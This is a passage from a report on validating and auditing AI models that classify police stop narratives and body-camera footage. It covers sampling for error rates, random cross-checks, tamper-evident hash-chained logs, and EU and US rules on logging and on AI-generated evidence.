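The corrected figure depends heavily on the two error rates. In the example, a specificity of 87% instead of 90% would lower the true rate to 13%, and a specificity of 93% would raise it to 19%. Estimating specificity to within three percentage points takes about 400 labelled lawful narratives. A department can't use error rates measured elsewhere. If the same model flagged only 8% of narratives in another city, the formula would give an impossible true rate of −2.5%, so the model's specificity there must be higher than 90%.

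Error rates can also differ between groups of records within one city. Suppose 16% of stops are unlawful in each of two districts, and the model catches 90% of them in both. Its specificity is 90% in the first district but 85% in the second, where officers use shorthand that the model often misreads. It will flag 22.8% of stops in the first district and 27.0% in the second, even though the share of unlawful stops is the same. Correcting each district's flagged rate with its own specificity removes the difference, but correcting both with the average specificity does not.

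A simple random sample may be too small to show this. If only 100 of 1,000 labelled narratives come from the second district, the margin of error on specificity there is more than six points. The usual solution is to draw extra records from small groups and give them less weight in the overall total. The same applies to suspects' race, where the differences researchers look for may be only a point or two.

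None of this tests whether the officer told the truth, because the experts label the same text that the model reads.

### Checking a sample against outside evidence

A cross-check can catch a false report, but the outside evidence has to suit the claim. A dispatch log records when someone called the police and what the caller said, so it could be used to check a narrative that begins "responding to a report of a man with a gun". Court data can confirm that a ticket exists, as in Connecticut. Checking the invented stop from the first section would require footage or a witness, because nobody called the police and no charge followed.

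Outside evidence takes time to examine, so an auditor will usually check a random sample. If officers have altered a share *a* of the records, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one altered record is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If 2% of records have been altered, the chance that 150 randomly chosen records include at least one altered record is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the collection, so 150 checks are about as informative for a million reports as for ten thousand.

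The calculation assumes that the evidence exposes every altered record in the sample. If footage shows the decisive moment in only half of the stops, the chance of catching at least one falls to 78%, and the auditor needs about 300 checks to get back to 95%. Even perfect checks leave a lot of uncertainty about the rate. An auditor who finds no alterations in 150 records can be fairly confident that the rate is below 2%, but in a department that files 100,000 reports a year, 2% is 2,000 reports. If he finds three, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to nearly 6%.

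A sample large enough to reveal a problem may still be too small to deter lying. An officer tempted to lie cares about the chance that his own report will be checked. In a department with 10,000 reports, 150 random checks give each report a 1.5% chance of being checked. If the evidence proves the lie in a third of those cases, his risk of being caught is 0.5%, which is above the one in 250 (0.4%) that made lying unprofitable in the earlier example. In a department with 100,000 reports, the same 150 checks put his risk at 0.05%. The department could add checks where a lie would be most useful, such as stops in which officers found a gun, but it would still need the random sample to estimate the overall rate because the extra checks cover unusual cases.

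A mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof of a lie, since many of the Connecticut mismatches had innocent causes. A sample of reports also can't include stops that nobody reported, so the auditor has to start from the other source to find them.

### Coding what officers do on camera

In the New York footage study by Voigt and colleagues, software first transcribed the audio, according to *AI for Research*, a web page about the study. Retired judges and members of the police department's Independent Monitor team had already classified some of the encounters, and the models learned from these which words tend to distinguish a stop from a lower-level encounter. The models then estimated the probability that each new transcript was of a stop. A recording with a high estimate and no matching stop report is a good candidate for review.

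Footage can also reveal behaviour that officers would not put in a report. A 2017 study of nearly 1,000 traffic stops found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black people, even after the researchers adjusted for several features of the situation. A Stanford team has since analysed more than 1.3 million videos, about 300,000 hours of footage, from two large Californian cities.

But a model that codes footage makes reading errors too, so it needs its own validation sample, labelled by people who watch the video. The New York models work from speech alone, so they would have no words to classify if nobody spoke during a frisk.

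Human coders can record such things, but they are slow and expensive. *Artificial intelligence in police research*, a study from Virginia Beach, tested how well a commercial program could replace them. In an earlier randomised trial there, people had watched hundreds of clips to find out whether a de-escalation course changed how officers behaved. The researchers ran the same footage through the program, TrustStat, which scores officers for qualities such as respect and calmness.

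The scores were related to what the human coders had seen, but not closely. Officers who kept repeating commands got lower scores for respect, with a correlation of −0.38, so the coders' observations account for about 14% of the variation in those scores. The human coders had found that trained officers repeated commands less often and tried more often to start a personal conversation. TrustStat gave trained officers higher scores for respect, calmness and tone.

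The results from both methods favoured the course, which is encouraging. However, Polis Solutions, which makes TrustStat, also sells the course, and it declined to explain how the program calculates its scores, which it considers a trade secret. The program had no information about which officers had taken the course, so it couldn't score them higher just for taking it. It might still give higher scores for habits the course teaches, whether or not they improve encounters. The human coding makes that less of a worry here, but a department that bought only the software would have no human coding to compare with its scores.

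Footage is also limited as a cross-check because the police control much of it. Officers often switch on their own cameras and decide where to stand. The agency stores the recordings, often on a vendor's servers, and decides who may watch them. Officers have less control over cameras that start automatically, for example when an officer turns on the siren, but a stop on foot may not trigger them.

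Auditors should therefore include missing recordings in their findings. Suppose they sample 150 stops, obtain 120 recordings and find that all 120 match the reports. Reporting only "no mismatches" would be true but misleading, because any false reports could be among the 30 stops without footage. Someone outside the department should also choose the sample, and only after officers have filed their reports. Otherwise officers could write the sampled reports with unusual care.

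### Which cases people should read

A department that can't afford to have people read every case will be tempted to send them only those in which the model has low confidence. Abrams and Choi's results by confidence showed that this is an efficient way to find errors, but it misses the errors the model makes with high confidence.

Suppose a model sorts 10,000 narratives, lawyers read the 1,500 with the lowest confidence, and 5% of the model's answers on the other 8,500 are wrong. The department wouldn't know about those 425 errors, because the lawyers would have read only the difficult cases.

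Confident errors are also likely to share a cause. A model may have learned from one district that "matched description" usually follows a detailed description of a suspect. If officers elsewhere use the phrase without any description, the model could confidently call all of those stops lawful. Their narratives would then not go to a lawyer, because only low confidence scores trigger that review.

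Random review across all cases solves this problem by giving every record a known chance of being read, however confident the model is. If lawyers read 400 of the 8,500 confident cases, they should find about 20 errors, which would put the error rate between roughly 3% and 7%. They would directly correct only those 20, but comparing them is more useful, because six errors involving the same phrase would point to a fault that the department can look for in the unread cases.

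In the New York study, ordinary random review found undocumented stops in 18.7% of recordings, while the 300 recordings with the highest model scores had a rate of 36.3%. According to *AI for Research*, those 300 took a quarter of the review effort, which implies about 1,200 recordings in all. That would put about 109 undocumented stops in the top 300 and 115 in the other 900. Reviewers who checked only the top 300, with no random sample, would miss those 115.

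A monitor who watched only the top 300 recordings would find more undocumented stops per hour, but he would miss half of the total and would not know how many he had missed. If he also watched a random 100 of the remaining 900, he would expect to find about 13 more. He could then estimate the total at around 220, give or take 60, after watching 400 recordings instead of 1,200.

To avoid automation bias, a reviewer should open the original record and write down his own answer before the software shows him the model's. This is slower than approving a summary, but it keeps the model's answer from influencing his.

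### Logs that expose later changes

An audit trail helps people find out where something went wrong. California's Senate Bill 524 requires part of one for AI-drafted police reports. A fuller audit trail, for any model that reads official records, would include the items below.

| What the agency keeps | What it can show later |
|---|---|
| The original file | Whether conversion to text lost anything, or the file held hidden text |
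| Each redaction, with its author and reason | What the model or the public couldn't read |
| The model's exact version and settings | Whether the same input still produces the same answer |
| The instructions | Whether the agency asked a leading question |
| The model's output | What the reviewer received |
| The reviewer's edits and approval | Who corrected an error or let it stand |

The model's version is easy to overlook, but a vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. An agency that later tries to reproduce a disputed summary may then unknowingly test a different model. Even the same version can produce a different summary because its word selection can be random, so rerunning the model is no substitute for keeping the output.

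All of this is useful only if nobody can change it later without being noticed. A common safeguard is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code.

In a chained log, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it:

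hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n + hash of entry n − 1)

Suppose the first entry is an officer's narrative with the shortened hash 4F2A. The second entry contains the model's summary and "4F2A", and its own hash is 91C7. The third contains the reviewer's edits and "91C7". If someone deletes a sentence from the narrative a year later, the narrative's hash might become B03D, which no longer matches the "4F2A" in the second entry. Updating the second entry to match would change its own hash, so the third entry would no longer match, and so on to the end of the log.

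However, a person who controls the entire log can recalculate every hash in seconds, and the altered chain will look perfect. Someone outside the agency, such as a court, an inspector general or a state archive, should therefore regularly receive the latest hash. If the agency then rewrote its log, the new final hash wouldn't match the outside copy. The software vendor is a poor choice as the only holder because the police are its customers. Axon's remark about sparing them "disclosure headaches" suggests that a vendor may favour their interests.

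Sharing hashes takes almost no effort and reveals very little, because nobody can reconstruct a long narrative from its hash. Very short entries are an exception. If an entry contains only the word "lawful" or "unlawful", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matches. Adding random characters to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

A chained log proves that an entry hasn't changed since the agency passed on the hash, but not that the entry was true to begin with. If an officer falsely writes "pulling on door handles" and the system hashes the entry a second later, the log will preserve the false statement, and it will still take a cross-check to expose it.

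### Matching the checks to the stakes

Research is the easiest use to check well. Researchers who want to know how common something is can tolerate many errors about individual records if they can correct the total. If labelling a narrative takes three minutes, a sample of 1,000 takes 50 hours, or 100 if a second expert labels the same sample. Most funded projects can afford that, and the published results needn't identify anyone. Researchers making claims about events on the street, rather than about what officers wrote, also need footage or another outside source.

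When a model screens records, checks should focus on the ones it doesn't flag, because a missed case may never come up again. For example, a public defender who uses a model to look for unlawful stops should have someone read all the flagged narratives and a random sample of the rest.

Discipline requires evidence about the individual stop, because a flag alone is too often wrong. Someone should watch the footage of the stop and let the officer respond. This takes a lot of work per case, but the department has to do it only when it wants to punish an officer.

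Prosecution justifies the most expensive checks, and an error can make a case look stronger or weaker than it is. Calder and colleagues give the example of a model that adds a detail to a witness statement. The detail may make a weak case look strong enough to charge. In a strong case, the defence may spot the addition and use it to discredit a truthful witness, and a guilty person may go free.

These checks have to happen early. More than 90% of criminal cases in England and Wales finish in the magistrates' courts, where there is no jury. Magistrates who rule a piece of evidence inadmissible have to disregard it and then decide on guilt themselves, but Calder and colleagues point out that having seen it could still influence them. Before police use an AI-written statement to decide on a charge, an officer should compare it with the recording and ask the witness to confirm it. The defence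 should receive the log along with the statement.

More checking can also reduce privacy. Body cameras record people at home, injured or in distress, and each audit lets more strangers watch the recordings. Checking a random sample of 150 protects privacy far better than running software over everything, which would create a searchable store of what thousands of people said to the police. The software might find more misconduct, but a department that keeps the transcripts could also use them to investigate the people in them. Deleting the transcripts once the coding is finished would reduce this risk but make the audit harder to repeat. A log also puts privacy at risk because it duplicates sensitive files, but the agency can keep the contents under its usual access rules and give outsiders only the hashes.

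### What European and American law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging in systems that it classes as high-risk. These include some used in law enforcement, such as those that assess the reliability of evidence. A tool that only summarises files may not count as high-risk, depending on what the police use it for.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and it mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

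An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives police forces more time to prepare for these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the category that includes law enforcement.

The logging duty should help investigators reconstruct what a system did. Article 12's general wording requires event recording, but not chained hashes or an outside holder for the logs. The duty also covers the AI system and not the officer's narrative, so a complete log could show how a model processed a false report without showing that the report was false.

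In the United States, the main proposal concerns what a party may present at trial. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they use. It doesn't clearly apply when someone who isn't an expert presents a program's output. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that, for example, no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

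Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap by applying the reliability standards for expert testimony to a machine's output when no expert presents it. The federal judiciary's evidence committee collected public comments until February 2026. Some commenters thought the rule was premature, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said that parties, especially in criminal cases, were already presenting AI output without experts. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes another objection, that hiring technical experts would favour wealthy litigants. The expense is a serious problem for a defendant who wants to use a model's analysis of police records, but he would benefit if the prosecution had to prove its own model worked.

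The committee then rewrote the rule. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, set out the new draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive notice in time to respond.

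A draft note lists questions for judges to consider, many of them similar to the checks above. They include whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless an expert can show by other means, such as validation studies, that the error rate is low.

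A validation study could still mislead a court if it compared the model only with lawyers who read the same narratives, because that comparison wouldn't show whether the officer told the truth. But the draft requires "sufficient facts or data", and under the note, judges should look at the inputs, so a careful judge could ask what supports the narrative.

Even if the rule were in force, it would cover only AI output that a party presents at trial, which leaves out many of the uses in this report. A model that sorts a case file or influences a charging decision may never produce anything a jury sees, and a defendant who pleads guilty has no trial. An officer who testifies from a report Draft One wrote would probably be giving his own evidence, because he signed the report.

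The evidence committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which matters for cross-checks that rely on video. If a defendant produced a shop's recording of the invented stop, the police might claim that someone had faked it. Under the draft, the police would need evidence of fabrication before the defendant had to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. The committee is keeping the draft in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with one, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

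Neither rule is close to adoption. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised Rule 707 for comment and to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to Baker Botts, the experts who met the committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to say how "AI-generated" evidence differs from the ordinary use of software. By early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a defence lawyer who wants to keep out an officer's testimony about ChatGPT has to rely on general rules, such as the judge's power to exclude evidence that would confuse the jury.
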